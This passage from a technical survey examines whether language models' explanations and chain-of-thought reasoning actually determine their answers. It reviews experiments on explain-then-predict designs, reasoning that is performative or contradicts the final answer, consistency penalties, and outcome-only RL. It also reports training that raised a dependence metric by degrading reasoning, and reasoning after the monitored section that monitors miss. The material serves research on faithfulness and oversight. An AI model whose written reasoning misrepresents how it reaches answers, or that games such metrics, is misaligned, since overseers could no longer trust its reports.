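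For example, Do and colleagues' photo model produced an explanation that followed the "Just because ... doesn't mean ..." template for neutral items. The explanation was irrelevant to the photo, but the answer network correctly chose "neutral".

A processor can make the same mistake, or ignore the explanations completely. Kumar and Talukdar tested for both by removing parts of the processor's input, and by replacing each explanation with one for the same label from another item chosen at random. The table shows accuracy on SNLI's development set.

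| Processor | Sentences and explanations | Sentences only | Explanations only | Sentences and random explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives all three explanations together | 91.7% | 91.2% | 72.9% | 88.5% |
| Scores each explanation separately | 91.6% | 33.8% | 69.4% | 88.1% |
| Scores separately, with extra training on mismatched explanations | 91.3% | 33.8% | 46.1% | 35.3% |

Removing the explanations lowered the accuracy of the processor that received everything together by only half a point. An answer head that receives the input can therefore make little use of the explanation, even though the explanation comes first.

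Scoring each explanation separately prevents this, because without explanations the three scores are identical. But accuracy was still 88.1% with random explanations, so the answer hardly depended on what the explanations said about the item. The processor seems to have used an explanation's form to identify which label it was scoring, then judged from the sentences whether that label fitted.

For the last version, the researchers added training examples in which the processor had to score an item's real explanation above random ones for the same label. Its accuracy with random explanations then fell to about chance. This is an improvement, but the processor could have gotten the same results by checking only that an explanation is on the same topic as the sentences, while still judging the label from the sentences. A harder test would use explanations that are on topic but contain a faulty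 argument. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that other shortcuts may remain, and argue that the design's main advantage is that researchers can look for them.

### Withholding the input

An answer head can't ignore the explanation if it receives nothing else. To measure how much this restriction hurts label prediction, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained separate T5-Base models to predict the label from different inputs. For the commonsense questions in CoS-E, the "explanation only" input includes the answer options but not the question.

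| Source of the answer | e-SNLI | CoS-E 1.0 | CoS-E 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and human explanation | 98.72% | 90.42% | 80.84% |
| Human explanation only | 97.67% | 84.84% | 68.63% |
| Model-written explanation only | 89.11% | 53.47% | 45.45% |
| Input only, with the answer written before an explanation | 90.81% | 64.84% | 55.61% |
| Input only, with no explanation | 90.95% | 69.16% | 61.75% |

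On CoS-E 1.11, removing the question lowers the score by about 12 points even when a person wrote the explanation, so human explanations often aren't enough on their own. On e-SNLI, the score drops by only one point, probably because its explanations had to be self-contained.

Replacing the human explanation with a model's lowers the score by another 23 points on CoS-E 1.11. The answer network cannot correct a bad explanation, so errors in the explanation carry over to the answer. The answer network also trained on human explanations but then received model-written ones, a mismatch like exposure bias in the opposite direction. The complete pipeline has twice as many parameters as a model that gives no explanation, but scores 16 points lower.

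Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that a network never trained on labels has trouble writing explanations that indicate the correct label. When the same answer network received explanations from a model that had written its answer before explaining it, accuracy on CoS-E 1.11 rose from 45.45% to 53.15%.

In *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2020) trained an explanation model and an answer model together, so that each could improve the other, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews. They ran into a similar problem, as explanations written without a predicted label were often irrelevant or misleading. Their answer model therefore receives the input and ten explanations from similar training items. After it chooses a label, the explanation model writes a new explanation for that label. This gives up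 the main attraction of explain-then-predict, because the answer did not depend on the explanation that the user reads.

### Contradictory explanations that the answer depends on

When the answer head receives only the explanation, the answer depends on it, but the model can still give explanations that contradict each other. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, tested the attention-based explain-then-predict model from the 2018 experiments. One premise describes a guy in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. Given the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model answered "entailment" and explained that snowboarding is done outside. Given "The guy is outside", it answered "contradiction" and explained that snowboarding is not done outside.

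To find such pairs, the researchers trained a second network to reconstruct a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation. They then turned each of the model's explanations into a contradictory one, either by deleting "not" or by moving its content into a template typical of another label. The second network proposed a hypothesis that might lead to the contradictory explanation, and the researchers gave this hypothesis to the original model to see whether it wrote exactly that explanation.

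The search started from the 9,824 items in the SNLI test set and found 1,044 contradictory pairs, 540 of them distinct. In a sample of 100, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, which implies about 443 realistic pairs. That is 4.5% of the number of test items, but it doesn't estimate how often users would see a contradiction. The search was designed to find failures, and three attempts to find contradictions by hand found none. But the search also required an exact match, so it must have missed contradictions that were worded differently.

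A contradiction between two explanations doesn't prove that either is unfaithful. The researchers imagine a model that answers questions about a photo of a dog. It might detect the dog when asked whether there is an animal, but not when asked whether there is a husky. "There is a dog" and "there is no dog" would then both accurately report what the model had detected, and the fault would be in its perception.

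The snowboarding answers could have a similar cause. The answer network received only the sentence "Snowboarding is not done outside", so that sentence did lead to the answer "contradiction", but the network may have reacted only to the word "not". The explanation also doesn't show why the explanation network generated this claim when it generated the opposite claim for a nearly identical hypothesis. Making the answer depend on the explanation moves the unexplained part of the decision into the explanation network. A user who reads that snowboarding is done outside still can't rely on the model to apply this fact to the next question.

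### How much do current models depend on their reasoning?

Today's reasoning models generate an answer from both the question and their written reasoning, so the answer does not have to depend on the reasoning, just as the output of Kumar and Talukdar's processor did not have to depend on the explanations. Researchers usually test for this dependence by changing the reasoning or cutting it short and checking whether the answer changes.

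The clearest evidence that the answer depends on the written steps comes from a task that the models can't do without writing them. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) gave 25 open models a puzzle with four letters in four boxes and a list of swaps. The models wrote the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a different one and let the model continue. If the answer depends on the written steps, it should follow from the altered arrangement.

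In the Qwen3 family, the answer followed the change 16% to 18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters, and 97% to 100% of the time at 14 billion. The smallest models rarely went back to the correct arrangement and mostly lost track and gave some other wrong answer, so their low rates partly reflect a lack of skill. But even on puzzles where their unaltered steps had been right up to the change, they followed it only 39% to 44% of the time.

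With four or more swaps, none of the models beat chance when they had to answer without writing the steps. With two swaps, the 14-billion-parameter chat model got 58% right without writing the steps. Xin expects answers to depend less on the written steps for problems like these as models learn to solve them internally. This would also explain why earlier studies found that larger models often depend less on their reasoning, since those studies used tasks that a larger model could partly solve without it. Xin turned off Qwen3's long reasoning mode, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

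Such models often seem to settle on an answer before they finish reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped three models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. The probability of an answer usually jumped at a single sentence and stayed high afterwards. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for Gemma 4, depending on the dataset, and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. After that point, the model often appears to question or recheck its answer but seldom changes it.

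The researchers kept only cases where the reasoning had made a large difference to the model's confidence, and dropped those where the model was right without it. Their results therefore show that much of the reasoning may not matter even when the model needs some of it, but not how often the model needs none.

As a further check, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, the answer stayed the same in 95% of cases. When they changed 20% of the numbers before it and removed the rest of the reasoning, the answer stayed the same in 61%. When they changed half the numbers instead, these figures fell to 72% and 27% respectively. The text after the jump therefore matters less than the text before it, but it still has some effect, since changing half its numbers altered more than a quarter of the answers.

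*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a similar result for single steps. The researchers replaced steps that had seemed dispensable when they cut the reasoning short with text of the same length from an unrelated problem. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Replacing other steps this way reduced accuracy more, but the difference was less than two points, so most single steps matter little to the final answer.

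### Changing the conclusion

Other experiments leave the reasoning intact and change its conclusion. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six open reasoning models. The experimenters added either a bare statement that a different option was correct or an argument for that option written by another language model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the final answer matched the new conclusion in only 20% to 46% of cases, depending on the model. On a set of factual questions, the range was 13% to 82%.

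Two of the models can be compared directly, because one is the other with additional reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. This training lowered the rate at which the answer followed the new conclusion from 41% to 30% on the science questions, and from 82% to 50% on the factual ones. These drops are large, but they come from only one pair of models.

Part of the reason is that these models can reason again after the reasoning section ends. One seven-billion-parameter model's answers to science questions matched a bare changed conclusion 23% of the time when it could write more text before answering, and 77% of the time when it had to answer immediately. Someone who monitors only the reasoning section would miss this later reasoning.

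But a low rate in this test doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignored its reasoning. If several pages of argument support option A and one added sentence gives the answer as B, a model that answers "A" may be following the argument. Before the additional training, the 32-billion-parameter model followed a conclusion stated without argument on 17% of the science questions and one supported by argument on 43%, which fits this interpretation.

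*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds evidence that models can recover from bad reasoning by using the reasoning itself. Models sometimes gave the right final answer after corrupted reasoning even when the researchers had removed the question, and larger models did so more often. Without the question, the models couldn't have solved the problem again, so they must have used what was left of the reasoning.

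Smaller models tend to make the opposite error and copy whatever answer the text states. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models solutions to school maths problems that were correct until the last line, which stated a wrong answer. Models with three to seven billion parameters gave that wrong answer 63% to 100% of the time. The rate was 30% for a 14-billion-parameter model and about 1% for a 32-billion-parameter one. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that models often copied a wrong value inserted at the end of their reasoning, and that deleting the end had less effect.

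This copying can make a test of dependence misleading. When Garcia introduced errors into the last third of each solution, including the line with the answer, a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 76 points. When he left out the answer line, the same kind of damage lowered accuracy by only 4 points. A researcher who saw only the first result might conclude that the model relied on the reasoning in the last steps, when it was mainly copying the answer. Xin's experiment avoids this problem because the change comes in the middle and the model writes the remaining steps itself.

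### Dependence on reasoning that isn't valid

An answer can also be right when the written reasoning doesn't support it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school maths problems after swapping the written solutions between unrelated problems. The models never wrote a valid solution, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems similar to their training data. The researchers caution that the models may still have done useful reasoning internally. But the experiment shows that a correct answer is poor evidence that the written reasoning is valid, even when the model always writes the reasoning first.

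Rewarding a model when its answer changes after someone damages its reasoning can raise the measured dependence of the answer on the reasoning by making the reasoning worse. *CRoS* (2026) describes two ways this happened. When the damage consisted of cutting the reasoning short, models learned to write shorter, less informative reasoning that often failed to derive the answer. Their answers became closer to guesses, which are likely to change whichever part of the text is missing. When the damage consisted of inserting mistakes, models learned to explore fewer alternatives and correct themselves less, so more of the inserted mistakes affected the answer.

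## Can a penalty for disagreement connect the outputs?

Giving one head the other's output changes what that head can use, but the loss still scores each output against its own target. A consistency penalty adds a comparison between the two:

$$L = a\,L_{\text{label}} + (1-a)\,L_{\text{explanation}} + \lambda D$$

$D$ is large when the answer and the explanation don't match, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalizes a mismatch. What the penalty teaches depends on what $D$ compares. If $D$ compares the answer with the one another model predicts from the explanation, the penalty trains the two outputs to agree. If $D$ compares the input words that influenced each output, the penalty trains them to rely on the same evidence. Comparing internal representations could also do this, but only if similar representations mean that both heads use the same input features.

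A penalty can train a model to base its label on its explanation only if the model generates the explanation first. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* cites PINTO, a 2022 method that adds such a penalty by altering the explanation while the model predicts the label.

### Which output moves?

Suppose that on the stick item the answer head gives "contradiction" a probability of only 0.2 and "neutral" 0.8. The explanation head puts 0.9 of its probability on arguments for contradiction and the rest on arguments for neutral. Let $u$ and $v$ be the two probabilities for contradiction, and let $D$ be the chance that an answer and an explanation drawn independently clash:

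$$D = u(1-v) + v(1-u) = 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74$$

Training can lower $D$ by raising $u$, which corrects the answer, or by lowering $v$, which makes a good explanation worse so that it matches a wrong answer. Without further constraints, training will do some of both.

A designer can prevent one of these changes by blocking the gradient, the signal that determines how training adjusts each output. If the answer is held fixed, the penalty pushes the explanation towards an argument for "neutral", while the explanation loss pushes it back towards the human rationale. With an explanation loss of $-\log v$ and $a = 0.5$, the total loss is lowest at $v = 0.83$ when $\lambda$ is 1 and at $v = 0.17$ when $\lambda$ is 5. A weak penalty therefore leaves most of the mismatch in place, and a strong one trains the model to argue for its mistakes. If the explanation is held fixed instead, the penalty changes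 the answer. This helps on the stick item but would do harm wherever the answer was right and the explanation wrong.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model in each of the two directions separately. In one experiment, the explanations are rules that describe how the model handles safety-relevant requests. Training the explanations produces rules that better predict when the model refuses, whereas training the behaviour makes the responses follow the rules. Both improve consistency, but training the behaviour changes what the explanations were supposed to describe.

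If the heads share parameters, the answers can change even when the gradient is blocked, because updates meant for the explanation also alter the parameters that compute the answer. Preventing this requires separate networks or a frozen copy that supplies the answers.

$D$ usually also has trivial solutions, whichever output changes to reduce it. An explanation that only repeats the answer always agrees with it. An explanation that copies the whole input can satisfy a penalty on influential words, just as it can pass the insertion test. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) checked their models for this kind of copying.

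### The simulator game

Hase and colleagues tried in 2020 to reward explanations for matching the answer without letting them simply repeat it. While a T5-Base model learned to answer and explain, a second model, the observer, learned to predict its answers. An explanation gained credit if the observer could predict the answer $\hat{y}$ from the input and the explanation together, and lost credit if the explanation alone was enough:

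$$r = \alpha\,p(\hat{y} \mid x, e) - (1-\alpha)\,p(\hat{y} \mid e)$$

The reward, like LAS (the researchers' leakage-adjusted score for explanations), mainly concerns agreement. They optimised the explanations, but not the answers, to suit the observer.

They set $\alpha$ to 0.8 or 0.9, which only weakly discourages repetition. With $\alpha = 0.8$, an explanation that reads "The answer is contradiction" scores $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ if it makes the observer certain. Suppose another explanation lets the observer predict the answer with probability 0.9 when the observer has the input and 0.4 when it doesn't. That explanation scores 0.64, only slightly more than the repetition. If the first probability were 0.85, the two would score the same.

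Training also can't pass a gradient directly through an explanation, because an explanation is a series of separate word choices. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with $r$ as the reward, and a second method that treats each chosen word as a blend of possible words when calculating the gradient. The table shows scores without and with the game for the blending method, which uses the logarithms of the two probabilities in $r$.

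| Layout and dataset | LAS | Answers the observer predicted | BLEU | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both outputs from the input alone, SNLI | −15.83 → −10.08 | 93.72% → 94.14% | 19.54 → 16.74 | 88.44% → 87.94% |
| Predict-then-explain, SNLI | 4.34 → 3.03 | 99.97% → 99.89% | 19.41 → 16.61 | 87.98% → 87.68% |
| Both outputs from the input alone, CommonsenseQA | −7.07 → −6.32 | 81.05% → 76.63% | 6.33 → 4.44 | 69.26% → 68.00% |
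| Predict-then-explain, CommonsenseQA | −1.31 → 3.08 | 92.31% → 87.68% | 5.43 → 4.43 | 68.95% → 65.58% |

The game reduced leakage, for example from 85.58% to 75.21% for predict-then-explain on the commonsense questions. But only one of the four changes in LAS was statistically significant, the rise from −15.83 to −10.08. Even that rise may reflect a baseline run that scored low by chance, because the same layout scored about −5 in its other two training runs without the game. The researchers had also chosen $\alpha$ to give the best LAS, which favours the game. On the commonsense questions, the observer correctly predicted fewer answers than before, perhaps because the explanations leaked less and added too little other information to compensate.

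Accuracy fell in all four cases, though none of the drops was statistically significant. BLEU fell partly because a penalty on leakage pushes the model's text away from human explanations, which usually leak. Each pass through the data took about four times as long as ordinary training on the commonsense questions and eight times as long on SNLI, even with a smaller model as the observer during training. Reinforcement learning was faster but unstable, and it lowered predict-then-explain's LAS on the commonsense questions to −9.15.

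### Does a mutual-information loss link the two tasks?

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, compared internal representations instead of texts. They started from *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, which trains a model to produce labels and rationales as separate tasks, and added a loss meant to raise the mutual information between $V$, the features the model uses for the label, and $Z$, the features it uses for the rationale. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

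The derivation has several weak steps. It begins with the information bottleneck, a principle for limiting how much a representation retains, and places an upper limit on $I(Z;V)$, the mutual information. The paper then argues that the small model's size already fixes the amount of compression, and switches to maximising the quantity it had just limited. To do so, it uses the bound

$$I(Z;V) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(v \mid z)}{q(v)}\right]$$

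where $q(v)$ is an approximation to $p(v)$, the distribution of the label features. This is an upper bound, and raising a ceiling doesn't raise what is beneath it. Maximising a quantity safely requires a lower bound.

The bound is exact when $q(v)$ equals $p(v)$, but the paper then assumes that $p(v)$ is uniform, which leaves only the task of making $V$ predictable from $Z$. Training could achieve this by making $V$ identical for every input. The assumption would then be false, and the mutual information would be zero.

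The loss that Chen and colleagues used in practice is even further from mutual information. For each task, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability at every position in the output. The method keeps each word's highest probability across positions and calculates the cross-entropy between the two tasks' lists. This favours outputs that contain the same words. On the stick item, the model could lower the loss by putting "contradiction" in the explanation, which is the trivial solution that Hase and colleagues tried to discourage. Yet two outputs can have high mutual information without sharing any words. If explanations contained "cannot" exactly when the answer was "contradiction", each word would predict the other, but this would not lower the loss.

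The effect on accuracy was mostly small. The table includes a variant with KL divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are.

| Model and training | ANLI | e-SNLI | CommonsenseQA | Arithmetic word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, separate tasks | 49.58% | 89.51% | 63.29% | 65.50% |
| T5-Base, with the added loss | 51.20% | 89.50% | 63.88% | 68.00% |
| T5-Base, with KL divergence instead | 42.00% | 89.42% | 62.49% | 67.00% |
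| T5-Small, separate tasks | 42.90% | 83.43% | 43.24% | 48.00% |
| T5-Small, with the added loss | 43.70% | 83.23% | 43.90% | 52.50% |

These gains don't show that the outputs became more closely connected, because an extra loss can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to its content. Random highlights did this in the work of Herrewijnen and colleagues.

The paper's other measures don't test the connection either. GPT-4 rated 50 rationales per dataset on a five-point scale, and the new loss lowered the average on three of the four datasets, though by far less than the spread between ratings. Chen and colleagues also measured the correlation between the quality of each rationale and whether the label was correct. It rose from 0.12 to 0.42 on the word problems, but with 50 items that difference could be chance. It fell from 0.66 to 0.53 on the commonsense questions and hardly changed on the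 other two datasets. Even a high correlation wouldn't establish agreement, because two unconnected heads would both do well on easy items and badly on hard ones. The association tests that Wiegreffe and colleagues developed would have been more informative.

The method should at least add little computation to ordinary training, because it needs no observer and no generated explanations. T5-Base took about 14 hours in total on one graphics processor for all four datasets.

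### Hiding the label from the explanation head

Masked label regularisation, from *Few Shot Rationale Generation*, is meant to make a predict-then-explain model's explanations depend on the label. During training, the method sometimes hides the label from the explanation head and rewards the head for being uncertain about each word of the explanation. The extra term is

$$L_{\text{MLR}} = -H(e \mid x)$$

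where $H$ is the entropy of the explanation head's word choices when it has only the input. The term gets a weight of 0.0001. Because the ordinary explanation loss still requires confident predictions when the label is visible, the head has a reason to use the label.

But the head could meet both demands by detecting that a label is present, regardless of which label it is. The researchers also tried penalising confidence in the human rationale when the head receives a wrong label, which would prevent this. Results were similar, but this variant takes more computation and works only for tasks with a fixed set of labels. On easy items, both versions also penalise confidence that the evidence justifies. The two sentences of the stick item are enough to write the human rationale, yet the method trains the head to be unsure of it until the label appears.

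To test the term's effect, the researchers gave T5-Base each possible label in turn and measured the share of items on which every label produced a different explanation. The term raised the average share across three datasets from 78.4% to 88.7%. The largest gain was on ComVE, from 54.8% to 74.7%.

However, a different explanation doesn't necessarily support the label. On e-SNLI, the explanations became less useful for predicting the model's answers, and the simulatability score fell from 6.01 to 4.54. The other two datasets improved by about 0.2 points each. The paper reports overall averages of 7.62 without the term and 7.88 with it, but the three scores without the term average 8.23. One of the published figures must be wrong, and the overall effect may well be negative.

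Masked label regularisation trains the explanation to respond to the answer, which is a precondition for agreement between them. It doesn't train the two outputs to rely on the same evidence. It requires roughly one more prediction per item. The published accuracy and BLEU scores are for the complete training method, so they don't show how much this term alone lowers either score.

### Rewarding explanations that contain the evidence

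A penalty on evidence is easier to define when the explanation consists of sentences selected from the input. In *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) trained a BERT model to classify a document and select the sentences that justify the answer. The model then answered again from the selected sentences alone, and again from the rest. Training rewarded the selection if the selected sentences led to the original answer, and penalized it if the rest did too. Selecting the whole document would score perfectly on both counts, so the researchers added a penalty for selecting too much or too little.

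This reward directly trains the model to base both outputs on the same evidence. A longer account of the experiments, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), found that the reward made the selected sentences better at preserving the answer. But the remaining sentences often still produced the same answer, because a document can contain several pieces of evidence that are each sufficient.

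On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, label accuracy barely changed, from 89.4% to 89.6%, but the share of items where the model both got the label right and selected a complete human explanation fell from 80.1% to 75.4%. This is a loss if the aim is to find the evidence that people would cite. The explanations may still be as faithful as before, because a model that relies on different sentences than people cite should select the ones it relies on.

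Free-text explanations can't be cut out of the input and tested in this way. In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) avoid a penalty by giving the explanation generator the influential words. They train a model on labels, extract the words that received the most attention, and connect these words in an extra network layer inside a second model, which writes the answer and the explanation. They report up to 12.18% better faithfulness than baseline methods. One weakness is that the words come from the first model, but the user gets the second model's answer, which may rest on other words.

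### Ranking explanations instead of adding a penalty

By 2025, researchers had a simpler way to train on a score that has no usable gradient. They sample many explanations from a language model, rank them by consistency with the answer, and apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the higher-ranked explanation in each pair relative to the lower-ranked one. They use the score only to choose the pairs, so no gradient has to pass through it.

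Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, used this approach to train agreement. Their models judged whether online reviews were truthful or deceptive. The score for an explanation is the change it makes to the model's log-odds for its own answer:

$$C(e) = \log\frac{p(\hat{y} \mid x, e)}{p(\neg\hat{y} \mid x, e)} - \log\frac{p(\hat{y} \mid x)}{p(\neg\hat{y} \mid x)}$$

Between 62% and 86% of explanations scored below zero, depending on the model. Zhao and Daumé conclude that these explanations are unfaithful, which seems too strong. If a model gives "truthful" a probability of 0.99 before it reads the explanation and 0.95 afterwards, the score is −1.65, though the explanation may still support the answer. The researchers had fine-tuned the models to answer from the review alone, so almost any added text might have made the models less confident.

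For each review, they sampled 80 explanations and formed pairs from the top and bottom of the ranking. DPO raised the average score by 1.8 to 6.6 points, though one model's average on hotel reviews stayed below zero. To test faithfulness, they trained student models on 10 or 20 of the original model's answers with explanations, then had the students predict its answers to new reviews without explanations. Students trained on the DPO explanations scored 1.5 to 9.7 points higher on F1, a measure of accuracy, than those trained on the earlier ones. But the original model was right about 94% of the time, so an explanation that argues more clearly for the right answer could help a student learn the task even if it doesn't reflect the evidence the original model used.

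In this set-up, the fine-tuned model supplies the answers and a copy learns to explain them, so training the copy can't change the accuracy of the answers. Sampling and scoring 80 explanations per review takes the most compute.

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) used DPO to favor explanations influenced by the same input words as the answer. A Llama model answered each multiple-choice question and wrote five explanations. The researchers estimated how much each input word influenced the answer and each explanation, then calculated the rank correlation between the answer's estimates and those for each explanation. They used the explanation with the highest correlation as the preferred text and the one with the lowest as the rejected text.

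The gains were consistent but small. For an eight-billion-parameter model on commonsense questions, the average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.21. Picking the best of five explanations from the untrained model gave 0.31, though this requires estimating word influence for every new question. Ordinary supervised training on the preferred explanations lowered the correlation to 0.11. Accuracy changed by at most 1.5%, and three annotators found the explanations about as plausible as before. Most of the computation goes into estimating influence, since one of the two methods needed 500 altered versions of the input for each output.

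The experiment also shows that training only on pairs of explanations can change which words influence a model's answers. With a three-billion-parameter model, the average correlation was 0.37 when the original model answered, whether the original or the trained model explained. It rose to 0.42 only when the trained model both answered and explained. With the larger model on science questions, however, nearly all of the gain came from the explanations.

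A more basic problem is that different methods for estimating influence identify different words as important. Admoni and colleagues used two methods, and training with one improved explanations little as measured by the other. When both methods ranked the same five explanations, their top-ranked explanations matched about 20% of the time, as often as two random rankings would. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) builds its training explanations from the single most influential input word, so its targets are only as reliable as the method used to pick that word.

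## What happens when reinforcement learning rewards only the answer?

Developers commonly train a reasoning model in two stages. First, the model imitates reasoning written by people or other models, with a loss like that of an explanation head. Then it writes its own reasoning, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the final answer matches the label. This reward gives the reasoning no target, whereas separate supervision trains the model to imitate rationales that support the label. So the model can write reasoning that supports any conclusion and still be rewarded, as long as the reasoning has the required format and the final answer is correct.

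### How GRPO treats a right answer

Much of this training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of responses, each of which gets a reward, typically 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, with limits on how much the model can change. According to *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), a single right response in a group of five gets an advantage of +1.79, while four right responses get +0.45 each.

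The advantage applies to the whole response, including the reasoning. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a model's reasoning derives X = −11, but its final answer is 10, which is correct. The response earns the full reward, so training makes both the derivation of −11 and the answer 10 more likely.

A mismatched response also affects the rest of its group, as *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) points out. Suppose four of eight responses have the right answer, but the reasoning in one of the four supports a different answer, while the other three are sound. Outcome-only reward gives all four an advantage of +1. If the reward counted the mismatched response as wrong, its advantage would fall to −0.77, and the three sound responses would each get +1.29.

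Multiple-choice questions make it more common for faulty reasoning to be rewarded. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 60% of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. It guesses right on 10% of all questions, so one in seven of its rewarded responses contains faulty reasoning. Some of that reasoning will still lead to the chosen option, so not every lucky guess is a mismatch between explanation and answer. In *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that training on geometry problems raised accuracy by 12.0 points when the questions were open-ended but only 5.6 points when they were multiple-choice.

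### Accuracy rises while consistency falls

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, measured consistency before and after GRPO. They started with a version of the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had already learned to imitate written reasoning, then trained it on about 9,200 questions about videos and images.

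They measured consistency in two ways. For the first, GPT-4o-mini read each response and judged whether the answer was consistent with the reasoning. For the second, the researchers shuffled the answer options, gave the model its original reasoning again and checked whether it chose the same answer. The last column of the table shows the results for ACRE, their method of rewarding consistency.

| Measure | After imitation | After GRPO | After ACRE |
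|---|---|---|---|
| Judged consistent, MathVista (maths with images) | 85.2% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| Judged consistent, MMVU (video) | 82.3% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Same answer after shuffling, TempCompass (video) | 5.9% | 10.4% | 17.3% |
| Same answer after shuffling, MMVU | 31.4% | 49.8% | 74.6% |
| Same answer after shuffling, VideoMME (video) | 12.5% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy, average of three video benchmarks | 61.1% | 61.5% | 63.7% |
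| Accuracy, average of two maths benchmarks | 56.8% | 58.3% | 59.8% |

GRPO slightly raised average accuracy and slightly lowered judged consistency. Human experts who read 50 responses from each of two benchmarks also found less consistency after GRPO, but by only three responses on MathVista and two on MMVU.

The shuffling measure, by contrast, improved with GRPO. Huang and colleagues attribute the very low scores after imitation to reasoning that ends with phrases like "thus the answer is (C)", which points to the wrong option once the options are shuffled. A model that copies the letter C from its reasoning fails this test, even though its answer depends directly on that reasoning. The measure therefore partly reflects whether the reasoning identifies an option by its content or by its letter.

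Other experiments found a much larger drift. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CLARITY*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only model, on questions from Chinese judicial exams, which can have several correct options. The share of inconsistent responses rose from 7% to 31% during training. The researchers distinguish three types of mismatch:

- *Over-exclusion*: the reasoning rejects every option, but the answer includes some of them.
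- *Over-selection*: the reasoning accepts several options, but the answer includes only some of them.
- *Dissociated answer*: the reasoning settles on one or more options, but the answer contains a different one.

Most of the increase came from over-selection and dissociated answers. Over-selection may be the milder fault, because the model might have dropped an option for a reason it didn't write down, whereas a dissociated answer contradicts the written conclusion.

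On image questions, Jia and colleagues saw the rate of inconsistent responses rise from 6% to 19% between steps 60 and 140 of training. Over all of training, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of responses that were both right and consistent rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. Almost all of the net gain therefore came from right answers that the reasoning didn't support. In the legal experiment, by contrast, accuracy doubled from 29.3% to 58.5%, and the share of right and consistent responses rose from 28.5% to 45.0%. Outcome-only reward made that model's reasoning a worse guide to its answers, but the model also gave many more right answers that its reasoning supported.

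*CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained four vision-language models with GRPO and had GPT-5 judge whether the reasoning matched the answer in about 719,000 responses from early, middle and late in training. Mismatches persisted throughout and often became more common. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was inconsistent on 8% to 16% of responses, depending on the benchmark. The smallest model, with two billion parameters, was inconsistent on every response to a set of visual puzzles, yet 51% of its answers were right. The judge also counted reasoning without a clear conclusion as inconsistent, so much of that model's reasoning may have lacked a clear conclusion rather than contradicted the answer.

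These studies differ on whether the reasoning or the answer is usually right when the two conflict. Huang and colleagues found that Video-R1-7B, another model trained with GRPO, gave sound reasoning with a wrong answer in 18.4% of MMVU responses and faulty reasoning with a right answer in only 2.5%. Cao and colleagues, however, found that the final answer was right more often than the conclusion of the reasoning. Rewarding only the answer discourages sound reasoning when the answer is wrong and encourages faulty reasoning when the answer is right.

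### Rewards for consistency

A consistency reward adds a term that depends on both the reasoning and the answer. The table compares outcome-only training with training that includes such a reward. Each study used a different judge, so the inconsistency rates can be compared only within a row.

| Method and test | Inconsistent responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ACRE, MMVU | 20.3% → 17.2% | 60.8% → 65.6% |
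| CLARity, law | 30.7% → 5.9% | 58.5% → 56.4% |
| CLARity, medicine | 18.7% → 10.5% | 63.6% → 66.2% |
| Groupwise ranking, five image benchmarks | 19.2% → 3.0% | 53.6% → 55.9% |
| CORA with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MathVista | 9.9% → 6.5% | 67.9% → 69.3% |
| CORA with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, visual puzzles | 16.3% → 3.4% | 76.1% → 76.6% |

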